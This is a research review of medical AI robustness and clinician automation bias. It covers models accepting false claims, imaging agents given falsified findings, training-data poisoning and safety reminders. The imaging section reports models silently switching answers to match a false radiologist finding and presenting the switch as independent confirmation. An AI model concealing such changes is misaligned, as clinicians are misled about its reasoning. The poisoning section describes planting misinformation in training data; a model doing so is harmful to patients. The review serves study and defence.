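Exam conventions probably explain only part of the effect. Everything in an exam question is normally true, so a model may reasonably treat the added sentence as part of the problem, as a doctor sitting the exam might. But when Zhou and colleagues warned three of the models that the added information could be false, the share of lost answers fell by only 10 to 14 percentage points, and most of the effect remained.

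Correct information helped much more than the warning. Average accuracy recovered to 70.5% when the prompt contained a true statement for the right answer as well as a false one for each wrong answer. On a set of especially hard questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 81.5% of its correct answers after one false claim, but only 16.1% when it could search the web. A web search can show that a guideline doesn't exist, but not whether a particular patient is allergic to penicillin.

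A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers then reviewed 89 responses to questions with a false claim. They judged that 34 (38.2%) gave a wrong answer that relied on the claim and could cause serious harm. Because 84% of the reviewed responses were wrong, compared with 62% of all answers, the 38.2% figure doesn't estimate how often the models give dangerous advice, even in this test.

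### A false finding about a scan

Some AI systems, called agents, can run other programs, such as one that analyses an X-ray. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, August 2026) tested what four Claude models do when such a program is wrong. Each model looked at a medical image and answered a yes-or-no question about it. It then received a finding that was the opposite of the truth, and answered again.

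The false finding arrived in one of two ways. In the first, the model could call an image-analysis tool, which returned the finding as data. In the second, the finding appeared in the conversation as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table counts only the cases that each model had answered correctly from the image alone:

| Model | Correct at first | Changed to the wrong answer after the tool's finding | Changed to the wrong answer after the radiologist's finding |
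|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 (83%) | 16 (89%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 (43%) | 12 (86%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 (20%) | 13 (87%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 (8%) | 10 (77%) |

Some of the newer models' apparent resistance to a faulty tool comes from not using its findings. Sonnet 5 never called the tool in seven of its 15 cases, so it didn't see the false finding in those. It changed its answer in three of the other eight. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false. It was mostly ignoring the tool, which protects it from false findings but also keeps it from benefiting from true ones.

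Deferring to the radiologist may be reasonable, since the models answered between 72% and 90% of the questions correctly on their own and a real radiologist would often know better. More worryingly, the models almost never disclosed that they had changed their answers. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that the diaphragm had its normal domed shape, with no sign of overinflated lungs. After it was given the radiologist's claim, it described overinflated lungs and a diaphragm that had lost its dome. A doctor who saw only the second answer would think the model had independently confirmed the finding.

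This was a pilot with 20 cases, although the researchers had planned 251. All four models come from one company, and the false findings came from a simulated tool. The two versions differed in how the finding was delivered as well as in the named source. One arrived as data the model had requested, and the other as ordinary text. Roy and colleagues therefore don't claim that the word "radiologist" caused the difference. To find out, they propose delivering a machine's finding as text and a radiologist's finding through a tool.

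Older evidence suggests that the claimed source of false information and the conversation around it both affect whether a model accepts it. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes a test in which a confident user asked models to confirm a wrong reading of an image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up a correct answer in 46% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59% (both models date from early 2025). Models gave in most often when the user posed as a senior doctor.

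### Reworded messages and missing facts

A patient's message can change a model's advice without containing anything false. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote descriptions of patients in a more emotional or hesitant tone, or changed or removed the patient's gender. Five models and ten doctors then decided whether each patient could manage at home, whether they needed to be seen, and whether they needed a test or referral. No doctor saw two versions of the same case.

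GPT-4o agreed with the majority of doctors 91.7% of the time on the original descriptions, compared with 90.5% for individual doctors. The emotional wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and the rewording often made this worse.

Some rewrites may have changed the medical meaning, since a patient who sounds more distressed could be more ill. To check, the researchers kept only the cases in which the doctors' majority decision stayed the same after rewriting. Averaged across all types of rewriting, accuracy then fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The doctors' accuracy barely changed, but the comparison favors the doctors because the researchers selected cases on which they were consistent. All five models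 date from 2024 or 2025.

Typing errors are another likely problem. *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (2024) cites an estimated spelling error rate of up to 7% in medical records and describes a test that adds one to four typos, such as missing or swapped letters, to each exam question. These typos usually leave the meaning clear, but a mistyped digit in a dose is more dangerous because the sentence still makes sense with the wrong number.

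Missing facts are harder to test, because a good clinician would ask for them. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 31 models 333 cases written by clinicians. Each model had to question a simulated patient, order tests and record a diagnosis within a limited number of steps. Among the newest models tested, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 87.4%.

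Opus 5 met every requirement for questions, tests and diagnosis in 29.4% of cases, Opus 5.5 in 28.8% and GPT-6 Astra in 24.3%, far lower than their rates of correct diagnosis alone. The standard is strict because a typical case has four required questions and five required actions, and missing any one counts as a failure. The high diagnostic accuracy shows that many omissions did not prevent a correct diagnosis in these cases. With a real patient, failing to ask about allergies might not affect the diagnosis but could make the treatment dangerous.

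Some models did much worse when they had to collect the facts themselves through conversation. DeepSeek-v4-pro diagnosed about 64% of cases correctly when the first message gave the patient's full history, but only 29% in conversation. GPT-5.4, however, did 13 points better in conversation. A hospital that tested DeepSeek-v4-pro only on complete case descriptions would badly overestimate how well it handles patients who leave things out.

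### False text in the training data

False text can also enter a model during training. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard tests did not change, so a buyer who relied on those scores would not have noticed the increase.

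The same researchers checked the model's answers against a database of established medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about one in five of its warnings was wrong. It would also catch false claims from a patient's notes, but only if they contradict general medical knowledge.

### When one tool's output becomes another's input

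Hospitals now use LLMs to write summaries that people and other tools read. A 2026 study of Epic's IP Insights, an LLM tool inside the patient record, examined 706 summaries from a group of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the researchers used an AI checker to split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 separate statements. The checker flagged 11.79% of the statements as invented, or about seven of the roughly 60 in an average summary.

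The researchers compared the checker with doctors on only five summaries, and the checker and doctors disagreed about roughly 3% of the statements. If all those disagreements were false alarms by the checker, the true rate of invented statements would be nearer 9%. The reported rate also doesn't distinguish a wrong date from a wrong diagnosis.

On average, the tool used only 5.8% of a patient's notes. This may be less alarming than it sounds because notes repeat each other a great deal, but a skipped note could contain the only mention of an allergy. When the tool summarized the same patient twice, the two summaries had the same meaning only 37.9% of the time.

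An invented or missing statement can mislead the next tool. A cofounder of Mendel, a clinical AI company, told MDedge that AI summaries had stated "no known drug allergies" for patients who did have allergies. Suppose a doctor copies that line into a discharge letter, and a month later another LLM reads the letter and suggests penicillin. The second model would be working properly, but from false information. A careful model might reject advice to drink cold milk for a bleeding gullet because it is bad advice for anyone, but "no known drug allergies" is true of most patients, so the model could detect the error only by checking the original record.

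The studies in this section measure each step separately, so none tracks an error from an AI-written summary through a second tool to a patient. The risk also depends on whether someone corrects the summary first, as doctors could in a Stanford trial of AI-drafted hospital summaries described by epocrates. But the first test suggests that the second tool would often miss such errors, since models accepted nearly half of the false recommendations in discharge notes even when prompted to look for errors.

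### Reminding the model to check

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence or two to the prompt. In a study published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, a team led by Mount Sinai tested this on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download. In each of 601 cases, the model received an instruction that conflicted with the patient's safety and had to choose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Some prompts included a brief reminder to verify the request or refer it to someone senior. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that potentially harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1% with the reminder, and that 19 of the 20 models improved.

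Other tests of reminders have had similar or better results:

| Test | Model | Failures without a reminder | Failures with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detail (2025) | Six models, average | 65.9% | 44.2% |
| Invented detail (2025) | GPT-5 | 65% | 8% |
| False finding from a tool (August 2026) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 50% |
| False finding from a tool (August 2026) | Claude Sonnet 5 | 20% | 0% |
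| Unsafe instruction (September 2026) | 20 open-weight models | 16.6% | 10.1% |

The GPT-5 result, from OwnYourAI's *New model, old risks*, is the most striking. A reminder can't teach a model any medicine, so GPT-5 must usually have been able to tell that something was wrong with the invented detail but answered as if it were real. *When Helpfulness Backfires* similarly concludes that models often follow illogical requests even when they know enough to see the flaw. The two Claude results come from the small imaging pilot and could be due to chance.

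A reminder could also make a model too suspicious. MediPhi's perfect score shows that a model can avoid every falsehood by refusing to answer, so a hospital should also count how often a reminder leads a model to reject true information or safe instructions. It should run each case several times, because a model that passes once may fail the next time. In the September study, the researchers repeated each prompt ten times, and in about a fifth of these groups the answers did not all fall into the same category. Some groups included both safe and potentially harmful answers.

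## Experiments in which clinicians received wrong advice

Researchers test whether clinicians act on a tool's wrong answers by giving them cases along with the tool's advice, some of it deliberately wrong. Even very experienced clinicians have followed the wrong advice. It is harder to say how many of their errors the advice caused, because the estimate depends on what the researchers compared the wrong advice with.

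Suppose radiologists judge 60% of scans correctly without advice, 80% with correct advice, and 40% with wrong advice. Comparing wrong advice with correct advice gives a difference of 40 percentage points, while comparing wrong advice with no advice gives 20. Only the second comparison shows how much wrong advice reduces accuracy below what the radiologists would achieve alone. Several of the best-known experiments had no group without advice, so they could measure only the larger difference.

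### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, which helps doctors decide whether a woman needs more tests. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves but told the radiologists they came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

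| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms for which the AI made wrong suggestions, an inexperienced radiologist typically got two or three right, and a very experienced one five or six. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Thomas Dratsch told RSNA that the effect on highly experienced radiologists was surprising. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which could mean unnecessary tests for healthy women.

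The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have rated the same images alone. Correct suggestions may have raised the figures of around 80%, and the radiologists might have given some of the wrong ratings without any suggestion. A BI-RADS rating is also not a diagnosis, and one that is a step too high or too low may not change a woman's care.

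In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI tool that marks aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On scans where the tool marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the tool, but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

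The false alarms therefore changed the inexperienced readers' judgments. The evidence for this is more convincing because the study compared their readings with their own unaided readings, rather than with readings made after correct advice. The result for very experienced readers is reassuring, but it comes from only a few people. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a much larger study, with nearly 800 participants ranging from members of the public to primary care doctors. They used an AI tool that explained its diagnoses of skin conditions. Its wrong answers had much less effect on participants with more clinical training, but still had some.

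### Does it matter that the advice comes from AI?

Doctors might follow wrong advice because they trust computers too much, or because they tend to follow advice from any source. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested these explanations with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight chest X-rays, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

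The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but the label made no significant difference to how many diagnoses they got right. Both groups did much worse with wrong advice, whoever they thought had given it. In the pilot test of Claude models on medical images, the models gave in more often to a finding attributed to a radiologist than to one from a tool, a difference these doctors didn't show.

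In Gaube and colleagues' study, about 28% of the radiologists got the diagnosis wrong both times they received wrong advice, and about 28% got it right both times. If every radiologist had an even chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, about 25% would resist both and 25% neither, so the results are weak evidence that radiologists divide into gullible and critical types. Two cases per doctor are too few to identify who is at risk of following wrong advice, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted that risk.

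Of the internal and emergency doctors, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. Wrong advice was especially harmful on X-rays where the abnormality was in a place readers often overlook, such as behind the heart. But the experiment had no group without advice, and some of these doctors would probably have missed the abnormality anyway.

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians accepted or rejected an AI model's recommendation in each of 21 invented cases. They said they trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, but they still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong ones (50%). They also rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%).

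Overall, the clinicians made the right choice 66% of the time. They would have been right 48% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, so their own judgment helped. But a hospital would learn little about how often its staff follow a tool's wrong advice by asking whether they trust the tool.

### Doctors trained to question AI

Training should help if clinicians follow wrong advice because they don't know how AI fails. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual reference sources and choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. For half the doctors, the researchers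 deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

Doctors who received recommendations from the model without planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

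These averages understate the effect because three of the six cases contained no planted error. If the doctors did as well as the control group on those three, their first choice was correct in about 62% of the cases with errors.

But some of the difference must come from the sound advice the control group received. A doctor who recognises a flawed recommendation and ignores it hasn't deferred to the tool, but she still lacks the help that the control group had. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the difference was due to this.

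The trial also had no group of untrained doctors, so it shows that 20 hours of training were not enough to protect these doctors, but not that the training was useless. The researchers have since tested an additional safeguard in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The model's age matters less here than in tests of the models themselves, because the researchers planted the errors.

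### When patients' recoveries contradict the tool

In the experiments by Dratsch and Gaube, the clinicians never learned whether the advice had been right. In practice, doctors often see what happens to their patients, and this might teach them to stop trusting a bad tool. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 English-speaking doctors recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform.

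Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as not very sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it in both groups.

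The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the doctors' ratings averaged 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

The doctors' choices helped hide the mistake. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, only because more of the first group received the drug. A doctor who compared those two figures would think the classification was right. To find the error, she would have to compare only the patients she had treated, 70% of whom recovered in each group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues described a similar problem, in which a forecast looks accurate because doctors acted on it.

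That can't explain the results of the second experiment, in which the drug did nothing and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, although the correct rating was zero. They probably remembered the patients who took the drug and recovered, and paid too little attention to those who recovered without it.

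It was reasonable for the doctors to follow the classification at first, because they knew nothing else about the patients and nobody had told them the system was unreliable. The mistake was to keep trusting it after dozens of results. Doctors who had a more positive attitude to AI or considered the system more reliable did not follow the classification significantly more than others.

Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, using a classification they did not describe as coming from AI. Together with Gaube's results, this suggests that much of what researchers call automation bias is a more general tendency to accept advice or labels. If so, warning doctors specifically about AI may do little to reduce it.

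### How many errors the tool causes

The simplest way to measure automation bias is to count how often clinicians' answers match the tool's wrong ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) used this measure in a simulation in which radiology residents assessed breast images. The count can overstate automation bias because clinicians might have made the same mistakes alone. For example, if a tumour is faint enough for a tool to miss, many doctors will miss it too.

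A trial of AI for lung pathology shows how much this matters. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, asked eight pathologists to diagnose 658 cases from tissue slides, both with and without their AI model, PulmoFoundation. The two readings of each case were at least four weeks apart. The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, which ended as follows:

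| Final diagnosis when the model was wrong | Readings |
|---|---|
| Matched the model, and the pathologist had been right without it | 12 |
| Matched the model, and the pathologist had also been wrong without it | 81 |
| Correct | 26 |
| Wrong, but different from the model's | 1 |

The final diagnosis matched the wrong output in 93 of the 120 readings, or 77.5%. In 81 of those 93 readings, the same pathologist had already misdiagnosed the case without help, so at most 12 of the errors were new. Treating the 77.5% as a measure of automation bias would therefore make the bias look more severe than it was.

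Those 12 are only 0.2% of all assisted readings, mainly because the model was rarely wrong. The danger of a wrong output is better judged from the readings in which the model was wrong and the pathologist had been right alone. There were at most 39 of these: the 12 that changed, the 26 that ended correctly and the one other. So pathologists switched to the model's wrong answer in at least 31% of them. A few might have changed their minds anyway, since people don't always give the same answer twice.

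The other 81 errors may not have been entirely harmless either. A pathologist who is unsure can order another stain or ask a colleague, but may not bother if the model's answer matches hers. In the trial, pathologists' average confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10 with the model's help. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports that when radiology residents changed only their confidence after seeing AI output, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. When they changed a rating, that reason was about as common as a better one, which was that the AI output showed them something they had overlooked.

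The trial's overall result strongly favours the model. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, with 477 diagnoses changing from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. In more than three-quarters of the remaining errors, the model was right and the pathologist reached a different diagnosis.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with a working AI model. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assisted readings, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the model to a wrong answer, and in 29, an expert who had been wrong followed it to the right one.

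This 7% is far below the drops in accuracy that Dratsch reported, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the 7% is a share of all 560 readings, including those in which the model was right or the expert was already wrong. If the model had been on the wrong side of 25% for four of the 20 images, for example, 112 readings would have involved wrong advice, and the 38 harmful changes would be 34% of them. Some of the 38 may also have been ordinary variation, because someone who estimates 26% one week could say 24% two weeks later. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so the study can't show how common this was.

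For numerical estimates, researchers can also calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the model's estimate is 40% and she settles on 30%, the weight she gave the advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of zero means she ignored the advice, and a weight of one means she adopted it completely. On a slightly different version of this measure, Rosbach and colleagues found an average of 0.51. Averaging two equally good and independent estimates is usually sensible, so this result isn't in itself evidence of bias. On average, the model's help brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth.

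Experts also moved their estimates towards the model's when it was inaccurate, though less than when it was accurate. They relied on it more when they had only ten seconds per image. They made 19 harmful changes both with and without the time limit, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit, compared with 19 points without it. More experienced experts relied on the model less.

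Older research also found moderate effects. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2012 review in which 6% to 11% of decisions changed from right to wrong after bad advice, and a 2017 analysis in which wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

### From experiments to real patients

Most of the experiments had far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate from a diagnostic tool:

| Experiment | Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Comparison |
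|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 30%, after ten correct suggestions | Correct advice |
| Gaube and colleagues | 265 doctors | 25% | Correct advice |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 doctors | 50% in the group with errors | Correct advice |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 68 nurses and physicians | 52% | Correct advice |
| Guo and colleagues | 8 pathologists | 2.3% | The same pathologists without AI |

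Researchers have a practical reason for this. With an error rate of 2.3%, a radiologist would have to read more than 500 mammograms to see 12 wrong suggestions. But the total harm depends on both the error rate and how people respond. In 1,000 cases, a tool with Dratsch's error rate would give 300 wrong suggestions, and one with PulmoFoundation's would give 23.

Clinicians might also respond differently if errors were rarer. People who notice many mistakes may start to check everything, so an experiment with many errors could underestimate how readily clinicians would accept a rare one. The evidence is mixed. Choudhury's participants learned after each case whether the recommendation had been correct, and lost points for wrong choices, yet they accepted half the wrong recommendations.

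High error rates can also be realistic. Most of Epic's sepsis alerts were false, and after the server fault at the Brigham, the hospital's antiplatelet alert was wrong for every patient already taking an antiplatelet drug. When a data feed breaks, a normally reliable tool can be wrong about a whole group of patients.

None of these participants used the advice to treat a real patient. They couldn't examine anyone or wait a day to see what happened, and they had less reason to be careful than a doctor who would have to answer for a mistake. Vinas and Choudhury also relied on participants from online panels to say truthfully that they were clinicians. An AI-generated entry in OECD's *Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making* classifies the study by Vinas and colleagues as an incident that harmed patients, but the patients, disease and drug were all invented.

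In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) used real children's records and a working AI tool that looks for signs of autism. When the tool was wrong, clinicians who had finished their training were right 67% of the time, while trainees were never right. The cases were realistic, but the percentages imply only about ten decisions with wrong advice, so one or two different answers would have changed the gap between the groups considerably. *Augmentation or erosion* rates evidence from simulated reading experiments and from trials without the right comparison as a "signal", which needs confirmation from better studies.

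The experiments could also underestimate the danger when the patient's data are wrong. Dratsch's radiologists had a sound mammogram, and Qazi's doctors had an accurate description of the case, so they could have found the error by looking carefully. A doctor whose patient's breathing rate was miscounted sees the same wrong number that the tool used. She may examine the patient thoroughly and still agree with the score, unless she counts the breaths again.

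## Experiments on safeguards: explanations, warnings, abstaining tools and human review

Some safeguards help clinicians notice a tool's mistakes, and others withhold the wrong answers. In experiments, people followed wrong advice less often after reading the tool's error rate, and doctors did better when each answer came with a confidence rating. Heat maps made no clear difference. When a tool withheld its wrong answers, clinicians left more patients without needed treatment than they did with no tool.

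### Explanations

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of whether showing clinicians why a tool gave an answer helps them reject it when the reason is bad. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

The participants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and severe breathing problem, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. According to The Hospitalist, they saw two cases without AI and six with an AI model's ratings. The ratings came from a reasonably accurate model in three of the six cases and from models the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. About half the participants also saw a heat map, which colours the parts of the chest X-ray that most affected the model's rating.

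Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far each type of advice changed that figure, in percentage points:

| Advice | Without a heat map | With a heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models therefore did much more harm than the sound model did good, mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose illnesses the patients didn't have. Heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the study can't rule out that heat maps prevent more than half of the loss.

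Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice the problem, because the coloured areas had nothing to do with the illness. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map might highlight areas of low bone density, which is common at that age.

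Suppose an 84-year-old woman is breathless from heart failure, and the model's heat map highlights the bones of her shoulder. Her doctor would have to work out, without help from the map, that the model was using thin bone as a sign of age and age as a sign of pneumonia. The doctor might instead decide that heat maps are always a little vague, or that the model can detect something in the bone that she can't. Radiologists might have understood the maps better, but the study did not recruit them.

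Some explanations are easier to check than the heat map, which gives a doctor no value to verify. If she thinks the man with the chest infection looks too ill for a NEWS total of four, she can see that his breathing rate scored zero and count his breaths again. Evidence on explanations in general is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

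### Warnings about errors

Vicente and Matute tested a simpler safeguard, stating how often the tool is wrong. In their first experiment, 175 university students with an average age of 18.5 pretended to diagnose an invented disease by deciding whether pictures of tissue contained more dark cells or more light ones. A supposed AI system gave advice on 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, always those with 40% dark cells and 60% light.

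Before starting, one group read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The pictures with 60% dark cells and 40% light are a useful comparison for those with wrong advice, because they were about as hard to judge but came with correct advice.

| What the students read | Errors when the advice was wrong | Errors on similar pictures with correct advice |
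|---|---|---|
| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 6% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 5% |

Wrong advice was associated with 24 percentage points more errors among students who had read nothing, but only six points more among those who had read about the 20% error rate. Vicente and Matute conclude that a warning should emphasise errors rather than accuracy. Their evidence is weak, because the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. The difference between students who had read about the error rate and those who had read nothing was significant, but only in the second half of the pictures with wrong advice.

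Students in the third group followed more of the wrong advice than any other group, but not simply because they failed to notice the errors. At the end they estimated that 22% of the advice had been wrong, close to the true figure of 17%. An early warning may work by making people look carefully from the start.

The warning did no obvious harm, since all three groups did about equally well when the advice was correct. But these students hardly needed advice, because they could see the answer in the picture. A doctor looking at a difficult scan often can't tell good advice from bad, so a warning might lead her to reject both. In the third experiment, people who had the AI system and a warning still made more errors than people who worked without the system. If a tool is worse than its users, a hospital would do better to remove it than to add a warning.

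### Traffic lights

Doctors can't tell from a general warning which answers to doubt. Qazi and colleagues found that a 20-hour course on AI did not protect doctors from wrong advice. They then tested a signal that changes from case to case, and reported the results in June 2026 in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

In the trial, 72 doctors with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations. Doctors in the treatment group saw a fixed reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, along with a percentage and a coloured light beside each recommendation.

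The light's colour depended on the average of confidence ratings from three AI models. According to the trial's registered plan, these were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, the model that also generated the recommendations. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's stated accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. For example, if the stated accuracy were 85%, ratings of 95%, 80% and 70% would average 82% and produce a red light, while ratings of 100%, 100% and 94% would average 98% and produce an orange one.

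Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14-point difference that errors made in the team's earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The interval is wide, so the benefit could be small. The trial also can't show whether the reminder or the light did more, because every doctor in the treatment group saw both.

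The score measures more than the final diagnosis. The trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah (2026), gives 18 points for the most accurate diagnosis and nine for a reasonable one. Doctors earned more points for listing alternatives, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps. So an increase of 7.6 points doesn't mean that 7.6% more patients would get the right diagnosis.

The planted errors probably made the task easier for the rating models. GPT-5.1 had not made these mistakes itself, so it had a good chance of recognising them. But it may rate its own mistakes highly for the same reason it made them. The other two models could still lower the average, but only if they disagree with GPT-5.1.

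The light would not catch a falsehood that all three models accept. In the Mount Sinai tests, models accepted 46% of the false recommendations in discharge notes. If three models each had that rate, all three would accept the same falsehood about 10% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, and 46% of the time if they had exactly the same weaknesses. Their mistakes are probably related, because models learn from much of the same text. The tests included small models with high error rates, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

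Agreement is even less useful when the patient's data are wrong. If a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy and ChatGPT recommends penicillin, the three rating models are given the same summary, and nothing in it shows that penicillin is unsafe for this patient. The doctor sees a green light, which could make her less likely to ask the patient about allergies.

### Tools that abstain

A tool can also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Developers usually estimate the benefit by simulation, assuming that doctors who get no answer will do as well as they would without the tool. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

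The clinicians again judged patients with acute respiratory failure and chose their treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw three cases without AI, then six with a real model's predictions. For half the clinicians, the researchers replaced the model's wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you" but left its other predictions for the same patient on the screen.

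The results below cover only the predictions that were wrong or that the researchers would have withheld:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the AI's prediction prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, a statistically significant increase, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly between having no AI and having the prediction withheld.

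Suppose a man has both heart failure and pneumonia. The tool rates heart failure as likely and chronic lung disease as unlikely, and abstains on pneumonia. His doctor prescribes a diuretic and may feel that she has explained his breathlessness. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the illnesses on the screen come to mind more easily, or that clinicians take an abstention to mean the patient doesn't have the illness. The figures fit the second explanation well. Clinicians left out 42% of needed treatments when the tool abstained and 41% when it wrongly rated the illness as unlikely.

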